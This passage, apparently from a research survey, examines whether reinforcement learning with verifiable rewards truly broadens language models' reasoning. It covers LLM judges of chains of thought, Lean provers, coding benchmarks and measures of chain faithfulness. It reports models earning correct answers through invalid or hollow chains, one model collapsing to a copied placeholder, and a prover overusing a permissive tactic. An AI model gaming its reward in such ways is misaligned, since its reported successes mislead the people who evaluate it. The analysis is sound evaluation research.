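Wen and colleagues' counts fit this reading. On 25 AIME problems, gpt-oss-120b approved none of the base model's 496 correct answers. If it had accepted flawed reasoning as readily as the three judges accepted a changed digit, it would have approved more than 90% of them. It also rejected many of the tuned model's correct answers, so it did not simply approve long or polished solutions.

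The test still weakens the central finding in one respect, because the tuned model's score consists of approvals, and an approval from such a judge is poor evidence that a chain is free of small errors. Some of the model's approved solutions probably contain a wrong step. It is less clear whether the model would lose credit for whole problems, since it has many approved solutions for most of the problems it gets credit for, and only one has to be valid.

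### How judging errors add up

CoT-Pass@k at large k gives a judge many chances to make a mistake that matters. Suppose it wrongly accepts an invalid chain with probability f, and its mistakes on different chains are independent. If a model has m correct answers to a problem and all m chains are invalid, the chance that the problem still counts as solved is

1 − (1 − f)^m

when k covers the whole pool. If the judge wrongly rejects a valid chain with probability r, the chance that it rejects all v of a model's valid chains is r^v.

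The next table is an illustration of these formulas and not an estimate for any real judge.

| Number of chains (m or v) | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved credit, f = 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Undeserved credit, f = 10% | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |
| Lost credit, r = 10% | 0.10 | 0.00001 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Lost credit, r = 64% | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |

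Sampling more solutions per problem makes a judge's wrong acceptances more likely to affect pass@k and its wrong rejections less likely to. If a model reaches the correct answer to a problem 20 times, always through invalid reasoning, a judge that correctly rejects 90% of invalid chains would still give it credit for the problem 88% of the time.

The 64% comes from the original judge under the all-correct rule, the strictest of the three. Under that rule, the judge passed only 36% of Taşaltı and colleagues' unedited solutions, so if all of them were valid, it wrongly rejected 64%. At that rate, a base model with one valid chain for a problem would usually get no credit for it, while a tuned model with 20 valid chains would almost always get credit. Wrong rejections can therefore produce a lead for the RL-tuned model even at large k, when both models can solve the problem by valid reasoning.

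The 64% overstates how often the judge rejected solutions, because 16.5% of its judgments across the whole test ended without a verdict and the all-correct rule treats those as rejections. If they fell at random, about 42% of chains would lack at least one of their three verdicts. The judge was also inconsistent, giving both approvals and rejections to 22% of the unedited solutions for which it finished all three judgments. Under the majority rule it rejected only 10%, so a single valid chain would pass nine times out of ten. The lower edge of Wen and colleagues' band, which uses the all-correct rule, is therefore the part most likely to penalise the base model. Their problem-by-problem counts use the majority rule and a different judge.

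Wrong acceptances can bias the comparison toward either model. They can credit the base model with lucky answers, which hides a real lead for the tuned model, or credit the tuned model on problems where it has hundreds of correct answers but no valid chain. On the AIME 2024 problem mentioned above, the judge approved one of the tuned model's 483 correct answers. If all 483 chains were invalid and the judge wrongly accepted 0.5% of such chains, it would approve at least one with probability 0.91.

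The weakest assumption in these calculations is that a judge's errors are independent. A judge that wrongly rejects a particular argument will probably do so every time, so it is little more likely to accept at least one of 20 valid chains that use the argument than to accept a single one. Random errors, even at a rate of 64%, can't explain why gpt-oss-120b rejected all 160 of the base model's correct answers to Problem 9 of the first 2025 exam.

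Random rejections could matter more on the nine problems, across both years, where the base model gave the correct answer exactly once, because a single mistaken rejection removes the problem from the base model's score. But at least four of those nine solutions contain clear errors, including the miscounted rectangles and the miscounted octagon colourings.

### Stronger judges and better prompts

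Stronger models are better judges, but by less than their skill at solving problems would suggest. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random guessing would score 50%. The smaller models fell short mainly by accepting more flawed proofs, and they were less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

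One of the six was gpt-oss-120b, the judge Wen and colleagues used for their problem-by-problem counts. In one example from Naik and colleagues, it repeated a flawed proof's faulty inequality argument and accepted the proof. In another, it invented a justification that the proof lacked. Both mistakes would inflate CoT-Pass@k.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) reports a better result for the same judge on a task closer to CoT-Pass@k, checking both the final answer and the completeness of solutions to competition problems. The judge's verdicts on 200 random solutions were 93.5% accurate, measured against GPT-5.4 with disagreements settled by hand. If few of those solutions were flawed, the judge could have missed a large share of the flawed ones and still reached this accuracy. It could also reject the easiest failures by their final answers, without assessing any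 reasoning.

Stricter instructions mostly make the judges accept fewer flawed solutions but reject more correct ones. Naik and colleagues tried a prompt that required step-by-step checking. Wrong acceptances fell close to zero for most models, but the models rejected so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Sun and colleagues used a short prompt telling four open-weight models to fail any solution with a logical gap, even if its answer was right. All four still did much worse on flawed solutions with correct answers than on sound ones.

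In a comparison at large k, a harsh judge prompt removes more solved problems from the model with fewer valid chains, usually the base model, so it is not a cautious choice.

Using several different prompts works better. Naik and colleagues had an AI coding agent search for instructions that would help gpt-oss-120b find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The 12 resulting prompts together caught 137 of the flawed proofs, while the strictest prompt alone caught 108. One prompt asks the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs. Some of these prompts, on their own, rejected over a third of correct proofs. A second search therefore combined a general prompt, run five times, with seven specialised ones, and accepted a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts were favourable. This raised the open models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and their consistency by up to 15.9.

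The gain comes from asking different questions, whereas three runs of one prompt repeat the same question. Twelve calls per solution would cost four times as much as three, which may be acceptable if researchers use them only on the problems that determine the result of the comparison.

Models built to score individual steps also miss flawed reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on their flawed solutions with correct answers. It caught 68% overall, with 91% of the circular arguments but only 49% of the missing steps. They suggest this is partly due to the usual method of making its training data, which rates a step by how often a model can reach the right answer from it. A strong model can often do so even when an earlier step is missing.

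### Two checks before trusting a judge

Taşaltı and colleagues recommend two checks for any score that relies on a judge of reasoning.

First, whoever proposes a judge should publish how it responds to inserted errors, by giving it several hundred solutions with damaged chains and correct answers. If its approval rate doesn't fall, its approvals don't distinguish sound chains from damaged ones. In the study discussed here, this test took about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen3.6 used to judge the main comparison. Ideally, the test should vary the size of the error, from one wrong digit to a false theorem, because the present results don't show how large an error between those extremes must be before the judges start to detect it.

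The second is to report CoT-Pass@k next to pass@k for every model and benchmark, at more than one token limit and with thinking mode on and off. Readers can then see how much the judge changes the results and whether unfinished solutions or judgments explain the change.

These checks would expose a judge that ignores the reasoning or hits its length limit. Resolving the dispute over RLVR also requires the judge's error rates on the base model's and the tuned model's own chains, and measuring those requires human readers. They could read just the base model's 496 solutions to the 25 problems where gpt-oss-120b approved none, and the tuned model's approved chains on the problems where it has only a few such chains.

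## Formal proofs and computer programs

Some tasks need no model judge because software can check the solution itself. A proof assistant checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the correct one. A lucky guess can't pass a proof assistant and rarely passes a test suite. If RL-tuned models still fall behind their base models on such tasks, guessing can't be the whole explanation for the crossover.

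### What the software checks

All the studies below use the proof assistant Lean. A theorem starts as a goal, and the prover applies commands called tactics, each of which settles the goal or replaces it with simpler ones. In a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n, one tactic might split the goal into two cases, n even and n odd, and further tactics would settle each case. Kim and Yun (2026) explain in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* that Lean checks each tactic against its rules, and that a core component called the kernel then confirms that the whole proof establishes the theorem.

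Lean rejects a proof if any step is faulty or any goal is left open. A proof that generalizes from n = 1, 2 and 3 would fail, because the goal for every other n is still open. Ordinary pass@k on Lean proofs therefore counts only valid arguments, as CoT-Pass@k would with a perfect judge.

Luck can still help a model produce a proof that Lean accepts, in two ways. First, Lean checks the proof against the formal statement but doesn't check whether that statement matches the original problem, so a bad translation can make a theorem trivially easy. This affects both models alike because they get the same statements. Second, some tactics search for a proof automatically, and a model can try one after another without much of a plan. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a family of 7-billion-parameter provers, describes their predecessor as often relying on such tactics to find proofs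 by brute force. A proof found this way is still valid, but it is weak evidence that the model understood the problem.

Testing a program is a weaker check than verifying a formal proof, but tests can still make lucky guesses rare. Suppose a task requires a yes or no answer on each of 20 tests. A program that answered at random would pass all 20 about once in a million tries, so 1,024 such programs would include a success only 0.1% of the time, compared with 64% for 1,024 random guesses at an AIME answer. Tests can miss faults, though. A program that calls a number prime if it is 2, 3, 5 or 7, or if none of these divides it, is right for every number from 2 to 120 but wrong at 121, so it passes if no test goes that high.

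Tests also don't check the chain of thought that a model writes before its program. A model might choose a shortcut that happens to be correct and pass without explaining why it works. A strict reader of a mathematics solution would call that an omission. Pass@k in programming therefore measures whether a model can produce a working program, which is close to what users want but isn't the same as producing a valid chain of thought.

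### A crossover without guessing

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, looked for the crossover in Lean. Their base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on existing proofs but not trained with reinforcement learning. They took most of their theorems from Lean Workbook, a large collection of mathematics problems translated into Lean by software, and kept only those proved in an earlier search that used a great deal of compute. They set aside 200 theorems for testing and trained on the other 9,600 for one pass with GRPO, sampling 32 proofs of each.

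On the test theorems, GRPO clearly raised pass@N (the same measure as pass@k) for N from 1 to 16. The gain then shrank, and at large N the tuned prover did worse than the base model. The curves stop at N = 512, where they are based on a single trial and one theorem changes the score by half a percentage point, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

To explain the pattern, He and colleagues first worked out which improvements could raise pass@N. Suppose training multiplies the chance of a correct proof by 1.2. If the base model proves a theorem half the time, its pass@512 is already almost 100% and can barely improve. If it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 rises only from 0.20% to 0.23%. Raising pass@N at large N therefore depends on making rare correct proofs more likely, especially those with a probability near 1/N.

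GRPO mainly reinforced correct proofs that the base model already considered likely. For the first 800 training theorems, He and colleagues ranked each group of 32 proofs by their probability under the base model, then checked which correct proofs had become more probable by the end of training. The most likely ones usually had, while the least likely almost never had. He and colleagues call this rank bias. It also appeared in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and no language, where GRPO improved results at the training difficulty but lowered pass@32 on harder versions.

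Rank bias readily explains why coverage fails to grow. For coverage to fall below the base model's, the rare proofs must also lose probability. This can easily happen, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, so any gain for the common proofs must be offset by losses elsewhere. He et al. suspect the optimiser rather than GRPO's objective, but they do not identify the mechanism.

Their remedy gives rare correct proofs a larger reward. With 32 proofs in a group, numbered from 0 for the most probable to 31 for the least, a correct proof earns

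1 − 0.25 × (32 − rank) / 32

so the reward runs from 0.75 for the likeliest proof to 0.99 for the least likely. Wrong proofs still earn 0. A second remedy is to go over each batch of proofs more than once. GRPO limits how far an update can move any one proof, so once the common proofs reach that limit, the later passes act mainly on the rare ones.

The next table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each method proved with 32 attempts. Training covered each theorem only once, so no prover had been trained on a theorem before attempting it.

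| Method | Theorems proved | Gain over base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 7,707 | |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 | 153 |
| Two passes per batch | 8,008 | 301 |
| Rarity reward | 8,023 | 316 |
| Rarity reward and two passes | 8,065 | 358 |

The last three methods also use a stronger penalty for moving away from the base model. He et al. tested that penalty alone and found that it stopped pass@N from getting worse but hardly raised it. On the 200 test theorems, the rarity reward improved pass@N substantially at large N and lowered it slightly at N = 1 and 2. A second pass does nearly as well in the table but doubles the time per update, from about 70 to 140 seconds.

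They then trained a prover with both remedies on 11,000 harder theorems. On the 200 test theorems, it reached a pass@128 of 88.8%, compared with 83.1% for the base model. On miniF2F, a standard set of 244 competition problems in Lean, it scored 50.6% and the base model scored 49.2%, a difference of three or four theorems.

For the dispute over mathematics, the main result is the loss under standard GRPO. Lean had checked every proof counted as a success for the base model at N = 512, so none was a false positive. A crossover can therefore occur without guessing, and Wen and colleagues' objection can't explain away all crossovers. Results in Lean can't show how much of the crossover on AIME comes from guessing.

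However, some of the base model's rare successes may be proofs it memorized. DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for the model included proofs of Lean Workbook theorems, so the model may have already seen some of the 200 test theorems. GRPO could then have made those proofs harder to recall. The proofs would still be valid, but losing them would matter less than losing a way of reasoning.

### Provers that keep their lead

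DeepSeek applied GRPO to the same base model a year earlier and got the opposite result. It trained the model on about 4,500 theorems that the base model could prove some of the time, again with 32 proofs per theorem. The table shows *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*'s scores on miniF2F and on the 186 test problems of ProofNet, which come from undergraduate textbooks.

| Theorems proved (%) | miniF2F, base | miniF2F, RL-tuned | ProofNet, base | ProofNet, RL-tuned |
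|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 samples | 50.4 | 51.6 | 15.9 | 18.2 |
| 3,200 samples | 53.3 | 54.9 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| 25,600 samples | 55.8 | 58.4 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 102,400 samples | 57.4 | 60.2 | | |

On miniF2F, the tuned prover's lead grows from 1.2 to 2.8 points as the number of samples rises, with no sign of a crossover even at a hundred times the largest k in most studies of mathematics. On ProofNet, the lead disappears by 25,600 samples. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning had improved the prover's fundamental abilities. The miniF2F result supports this, but the lead at 102,400 samples is only seven theorems out of 244, with no error range, and it falls to three when the provers write no reasoning in comments alongside the proof.

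The two studies used the same base model and algorithm, so something else must explain the difference between them. DeepSeek used a learning rate five times as high and chose theorems of moderate difficulty. The test sets also differed. He and colleagues tested mainly on their own 200 theorems because results on miniF2F had varied too much at their scale of training.

The test set alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek's tuned prover scored 87.5% at 128 samples on the same 200 theorems, 4.4 percentage points above the base model. But DeepSeek took its training theorems from a pool that included Lean Workbook, so the prover may have been trained on some of those 200. A fair comparison would require running both tuned provers on new theorems with thousands of samples each.

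Other provers fall between these two results. In an experiment for *Goedel-Prover* (2025), GRPO raised a fine-tuned prover's score on miniF2F from 57.5% to 60.5% at 32 samples, but only from 62.7% to 63.1% at 3,200, a difference of one theorem. The tuned prover also used the tactic "try", which lets a proof continue whether or not a step works, about five times per proof, up from 1.5. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that late in training, pass@1 kept rising while pass@32 fell, both during fine-tuning on written proofs and during reinforcement learning. Averaging the trained model's weights with those of the model it started from raised pass@32 again. Some loss of variety may therefore come from prolonged training of either kind, rather than from reinforcement learning in particular.

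In 2026, Kim and Yun retested DeepSeek's two provers with up to 64 samples, and the tuned one led by 1.3 points on miniF2F and 2.4 on ProofNet. Their own method, which rewards individual tactics as well as complete proofs, improved a different prover by 2.5 points on miniF2F at 64 samples but did not change its score on ProofNet. He and colleagues' tuned prover was also ahead at small N, so a lead at 64 samples is weak evidence against a crossover at larger N.

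Burton (2026) found in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* that DeepSeek's tuned prover solved 42 miniF2F problems with 32 samples and still 42 with 64. For nearly half the problems, every sampled proof opened with the same tactic. Supplying a varied set of opening tactics raised the number solved in 16 attempts from 38 to 55, so the plateau came more from a narrow choice of openings than from a limit on what the prover could prove.

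These figures should be treated with caution, because 42 problems is only 17% of the benchmark, while DeepSeek reports 50% for the same prover at 32 samples. Burton used a lower temperature and a shorter token limit, which may explain part of the difference. The plateau also isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since a prover trained only by fine-tuning solved 90 problems with both 16 and 32 samples.

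Burton also reports that DeepSeek's pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, proved nothing in 64 attempts. Burton's prompt contained no examples, and the model often wrote "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or merely repeated the theorem. When DeepSeek put three worked examples in the prompt, the same model proved 29.7% of the problems with 128 samples. A perfect checker thus doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a pretrained model can fail simply because it doesn't produce the right format. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues also gave their base models no examples, which makes those models' high coverage more impressive.

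### Opposite results in programming

Yue et al. and Wen et al. agree that pass@k is a reliable measure for programming, but they report opposite results. Both rely mainly on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems that its maintainers keep extending. None of the base models in these comparisons is purely pretrained.

| Study | Base model | RL-tuned model | Problems | Result at large k |
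|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M (instruction-tuned) | CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B | LiveCodeBench v5, HumanEval+, MBPP+ | Base catches up or overtakes |
| Yue and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (distilled) | DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench v5 | Base catches up or overtakes |
| Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (distilled) | AceReason-Nemotron-7B | LiveCodeBench v1 to v6 | Tuned model leads on most versions |
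| Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (distilled) | Skywork-OR1-7B | LiveCodeBench v6 | Tuned model leads |

Yue and colleagues list the problems that the first pair of models solved in one stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The base model solved 23 and CodeR1-Zero solved 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems, so four were solved only by the base model and one only by the tuned model. If neither model had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The problem that only the tuned model solved shows that its successes are not strictly a subset of the base model's, although another run of the base model might solve it too.

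The number of samples doesn't explain the disagreement. More samples should help a base model catch up, and Wen and colleagues went up to k = 1,024, at least as high as Yue and colleagues went on any benchmark. Wen and colleagues started from a distilled model, but that isn't enough to explain the disagreement either, since DeepCoder-14B also started from a distilled model in the same family. But DeepCoder's base model is twice the size of theirs and may have had less to gain from the training.

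Problem difficulty explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Skywork-OR1-7B's lead at large k came entirely from medium and hard problems, because both models eventually solved nearly all the easy ones. Most HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems require only a short function, so a base model may catch up there because both models can solve nearly all of them. But difficulty can't explain the disagreement on LiveCodeBench v5, which both studies used. Yue and colleagues tested 279 of its problems, from August 2024 to January 2025, and still found that the base models caught up.

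That leaves the training itself as a likely cause. CodeR1-Zero trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems from LeetCode and TACO, while AceReason-Nemotron-7B trained on mathematics and programming. Wen and colleagues credit AceReason-Nemotron-7B's lead to a high-quality training recipe. They may be right, but this explains little without a way to tell beforehand which recipes are high-quality. The two studies compare finished models that differ in data, training length and settings at once, so they can't show which of these matters.

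Token limits could also contribute, as they did in Yang's experiments in mathematics. Yue and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens for DeepCoder and its base model. If the limit in Wen and colleagues' tests cut off the distilled model more often, part of the lead would come from shorter solutions rather than better programming. Counting the unfinished programs at each limit would easily settle this.

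A more thorough test would run all four pairs on the same LiveCodeBench problems, with the same token limit and 1,024 samples each. If DeepCoder still fell behind while AceReason and Skywork kept their leads, training copies of a single distilled model with each recipe could help show what causes the difference.

The mathematics version of Skywork had no distinct lead over the same distilled model at large k, even under CoT-Pass@k. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programming version did better because running programs provides feedback from which a distilled model can still learn. A simpler possibility is that the distilled model had more left to learn in programming. Its pass@k on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6 was still far from 100% at k = 1,024, while on AIME both models were close to 100%.

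## Generated problems and direct measures of reasoning quality

Lean can check proofs and test suites can check programs, but neither can check reasoning written in ordinary words. Some researchers therefore generate problems with a program that records every step of the correct solution, so a checker can compare a model's steps with the recorded ones without using a model as a judge. Others measure a property of the chain of thought by a fixed procedure, such as cutting the chain short to see whether the answer changes.

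### Comparing a model's steps with the true ones

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated problems, so they knew exactly what each base model's training data contained. (This Yue is not the lead author of the study of crossovers.) Their generator starts from a graph of quantities, in which an arrow from A to B means that computing B requires A. It then assigns numbers and words the problem as a story about a zoo, a school system or a film festival. Problems are harder when their graphs contain more arithmetic operations.

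In one of the generated problems, Westhaven City has 3 public high schools and the same number of elementary schools. Another city, Brightford, also has 3 elementary schools. A model that used Brightford's number for Westhaven's elementary schools would get the right number from the wrong city, and every later step could still be correct.

Their checker would reject that solution. It splits the text into steps that each define one quantity, then records each quantity's value and the earlier quantities used to compute it. A sample counts only if its final answer is correct and it includes every quantity in the true solution with the right value and inputs, though it may also contain extra steps. Pass@k in this study is therefore in effect CoT-Pass@k with a program as the judge.

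The program is consistent, but it would reject a sound solution that took a different route. This should be rare with models trained on only one style of solution. The program also compares inputs and values but not operations, so it would accept 2 + 2 where the problem requires 2 × 2.

### When reinforcement learning raises pass@128

Zhang and colleagues trained the base models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained them with GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one range of difficulty at a time, and measured pass@k for k up to 128.

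| Operations in the test problem | Base model's pass@128 | Effect of GRPO on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | close to 100% | no gain from any training range |
| 11–14 | above zero | rises after training on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 | close to zero | rises after training on 11–14 operations |

The largest gain was 42 points. On the easiest problems, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128, so it only made the model more reliable on them. Training on problems with 7–10 or 17–20 operations achieved little. The model had nothing left to learn from the easier ones, and nearly every sample failed on the harder ones, so GRPO had almost no correct samples to reinforce.

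Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the dispute. In their view, studies find no gain at large k when they test models on material that pretraining already covered well, and find a gain when they use tasks the base model can barely do. That fits Wen and colleagues' finding that the tuned model leads on AIME but not on MATH-500.

The base model also has to know the basic operations in a given setting before reinforcement learning can combine them. In another experiment, pretraining covered zoo problems of every difficulty but only the simplest school problems, with two operations each. When school problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, GRPO on an even mix of zoo and school problems did not transfer the model's skill to school problems. At 1%, the skill transferred even to school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

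This is the clearest evidence from generated problems that RLVR can increase the number of problems a model solves by valid steps. But a pass@128 close to zero doesn't rule out rarer successes. The base models had never seen a solution with more than ten operations, so part of the gain may come from learning to write longer solutions.

Further training on written solutions can also produce the gain. Zhang and colleagues compared GRPO with this kind of training on problems with 11–14 operations, using the same amount of compute. On new problems of that length, training on written solutions, alone or with a little GRPO, worked better than GRPO alone. On problems with 15–20 operations, a mix with most of the compute spent on GRPO did better.

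### Rewarding the steps as well

Up to this point, the checker had served only to score the models, and the reward depended on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues then put the steps into the reward:

R = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (share of the true steps that the model got right)

With α = 0.2, pass@1 on problems with 15–20 operations was 4 to 5 points higher than with the answer-only reward, and the chains contained fewer structural errors such as missing quantities. A stricter version, which rewarded a right answer only if every step was also right, helped too. These gains are on the first attempt, so they show better reliability more than wider coverage.

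Rewarding steps can also backfire. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K and compared several rewards:

| Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K | Correct answers, 1,319 questions (%) | Valid chains, 45 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.1 | 56 |
| Reward for the answer only | 53.8 | 40 |
| Reward for matching steps only | 63.7 | 22 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1 | 60 |

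The model rewarded only for steps had the most correct answers and the fewest valid chains. It wrote long, repetitive solutions that often contained contradictions. Palandye and colleagues suspect that rewarding each matching step encourages a model to write too many steps. Zhang and colleagues' reward avoids this because it counts how many of the true steps are present and gives no credit for repeats.

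The drop from 56% to 40% under the usual answer-only reward would be evidence against the claim that RLVR improves reasoning, but it is a difference of seven questions out of 45 in a single training run and could easily be chance. The paper also labels a column of plain final-answer accuracy "CoT-Pass@1", so those figures are not comparable with Wen and colleagues' figures of the same name.

In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend step rewards beyond arithmetic by rewarding individual inferences in logic problems. They report average improvements over strong baselines of 6.39% for Qwen3 and 5.00% for Llama-3.1 on six benchmarks.

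### Local coherence

Ordinary word problems come without a stored graph, so checking them usually brings a model back in as judge. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, call a chain coherent if GPT-4o, after translating it into formal logic, finds none of four kinds of error:

- a false premise, such as misreading a monthly salary as an annual one
- a false rule, which covers wrong operations and missing steps
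- a slip in arithmetic
- a final answer in the wrong format

They distinguish this from validity, which requires the whole argument to be sound. A chain can fail to establish its answer even when every line looks fine on its own, but in practice a list that includes misread problems and missing steps already covers much of what makes a chain invalid.

Samineni and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-0.5B before and after GRPO on GSM8K, with 1, 4 and 16 samples per problem. They count a problem as coherently solved if at least one sample has the right answer and no tagged error, the same rule as CoT-Pass@k. On problems that both models answered correctly, the tuned model was coherent up to 96% of the time and consistently ahead of the base model. On problems that only the tuned model answered correctly, it was coherent about 85% of the time. They contrast that with 0% for the base model, but that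 figure is 0% by definition because the base model answered none of those problems correctly.

I put little weight on the percentages. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 57.8% of a test set in which half the solutions had no errors, so a judge that always answered "no error" would have scored 50%. GPT-4o was also instructed not to flag an error when in doubt, which makes every model look more coherent.

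Samineni and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves local coherence without necessarily producing valid or correct solutions. This is a sensible warning, since a chain without tagged errors may still be unsound. But they scored coherence only where the answer was right and never measured validity separately, so their data don't show coherence and validity diverging. They also used only 16 samples, too few to detect crossovers that appear at tens or hundreds.

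### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure two other properties. Causal importance is the extent to which a model's answer depends on its chain. They cut a chain of T tokens after the first i tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pᵢ that it gives the same answer as it did after the full chain. The score is

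CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pᵢ, p_T), summed over i = 1 to T

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start of the chain as at the end, every term is near zero and the chain made no difference. This measure needs no judge, and it concerns faithfulness, not validity.

Sufficiency is the extent to which the chain alone leads to an answer. Yu and colleagues still rely on a model to measure it. They delete the stated answer from the chain and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the remaining steps to an answer, once with the original question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Scores from a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had a correlation of 0.97 with these, but both models come from OpenAI and could make the same errors. The test also doesn't measure whether the answer or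 the steps are correct.

One study applied RLVR to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, one task at a time. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

The results differ considerably by task. In advanced geometry, the tuned model wrote out slopes, line equations and intersections, and both scores rose. Causal importance also rose on countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. On a task that applies a series of operations to a matrix, accuracy improved, but the chain shrank to a vague plan and both scores fell. They ended near zero on other puzzles too, including small sudokus and counting the ones in a binary number. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder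 copied from its instructions.

Yu and colleagues explained this by training a second set of models to answer directly, without a chain. On the tasks where both scores had ended low, these models did about as well as those that wrote chains, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the models that wrote chains scored 18 points higher. The chains therefore deteriorated under RLVR mostly on tasks the model could do without them.

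On the most difficult level of MATH, by contrast, RLVR raised accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This is consistent with the claim that RLVR improves reasoning, but an example chain from Yu and colleagues shows how sufficiency differs from validity. The problem is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and area 4.5. The tuned model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), takes half of 6 × 1.5, and also gets 4.5. The chain would probably count as sufficient because anyone can follow the calculation to the answer without seeing the question, but it is a false positive as a solution because it uses the wrong region.

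Changes to training can raise these low scores. On eight tasks where both measures had collapsed, Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model (Qwen2.5-1.5B or 3B, depending on the experiment) on a few reasoning chains written by OpenAI's o3-mini before applying RLVR. With 64 of these chains, sufficiency after RLVR was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without them. Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. Yu and colleagues did not compare models at large k, so these results don't show whether the tuned models gained or lost coverage.

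### Right answers with invalid steps

A model trained only on valid chains can still reach correct answers through invalid ones. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, another generator of word problems with a stored graph. All its arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 once they reach 23. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems, 4,096 at each length.

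| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid chain | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

In 352 of the 750 cases at the greatest length, the checker could not parse the chain, though a human reader might accept some of those. In another 377, a step used the wrong inputs. The final answer was usually still correct because the wrong input happened to give the same value (234 cases) or because a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero (119 cases). The checker traced none of the 750 cases to bad arithmetic, so a judge that looked only for miscalculations would have missed these faults.

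With only 23 possible values and many zeros, mistakes cancel out more often here than in ordinary arithmetic. The trend with difficulty is more informative than the 31.6% figure, and it matches what human readers found for Minerva on MATH.

These models were not trained with reinforcement learning, and each gave one solution per problem, so the study can't establish whether RLVR makes invalid chains more or less common. But it shows that false positives can occur without a flawed reward and become more common on problems harder than those in training, which are also the problems that matter most at large k.

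### Mazes before and after reinforcement learning

One study used a program to check reasoning chains from before and after GRPO, and its results conflict. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30 × 30 maze. Before giving the path, the model writes a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. The log lists each cell when the search discovers it and again when the search has finished with it. A checker replays the log and rejects it if, for example, the search enters a wall, finishes with a cell it never discovered, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

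They trained one model on corridor mazes without loops and another on cave-like mazes with loops, then trained each with GRPO on more mazes of the same kind. The last column of the table is the product of the other two and equals CoT-Pass@1 with this checker as the judge.

| Model and GRPO checkpoint | Correct paths (%) | Valid logs among correct paths (%) | Correct and valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
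| Corridors, before GRPO | 79.9 | 97.1 | 77.6 |
| Corridors, 70 | 88.9 | 97.9 | 87.0 |
| Corridors, 140 | 89.6 | 98.2 | 88.0 |
| Caves, before GRPO | 56.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 |
| Caves, 70 | 82.4 | 65.3 | 53.8 |
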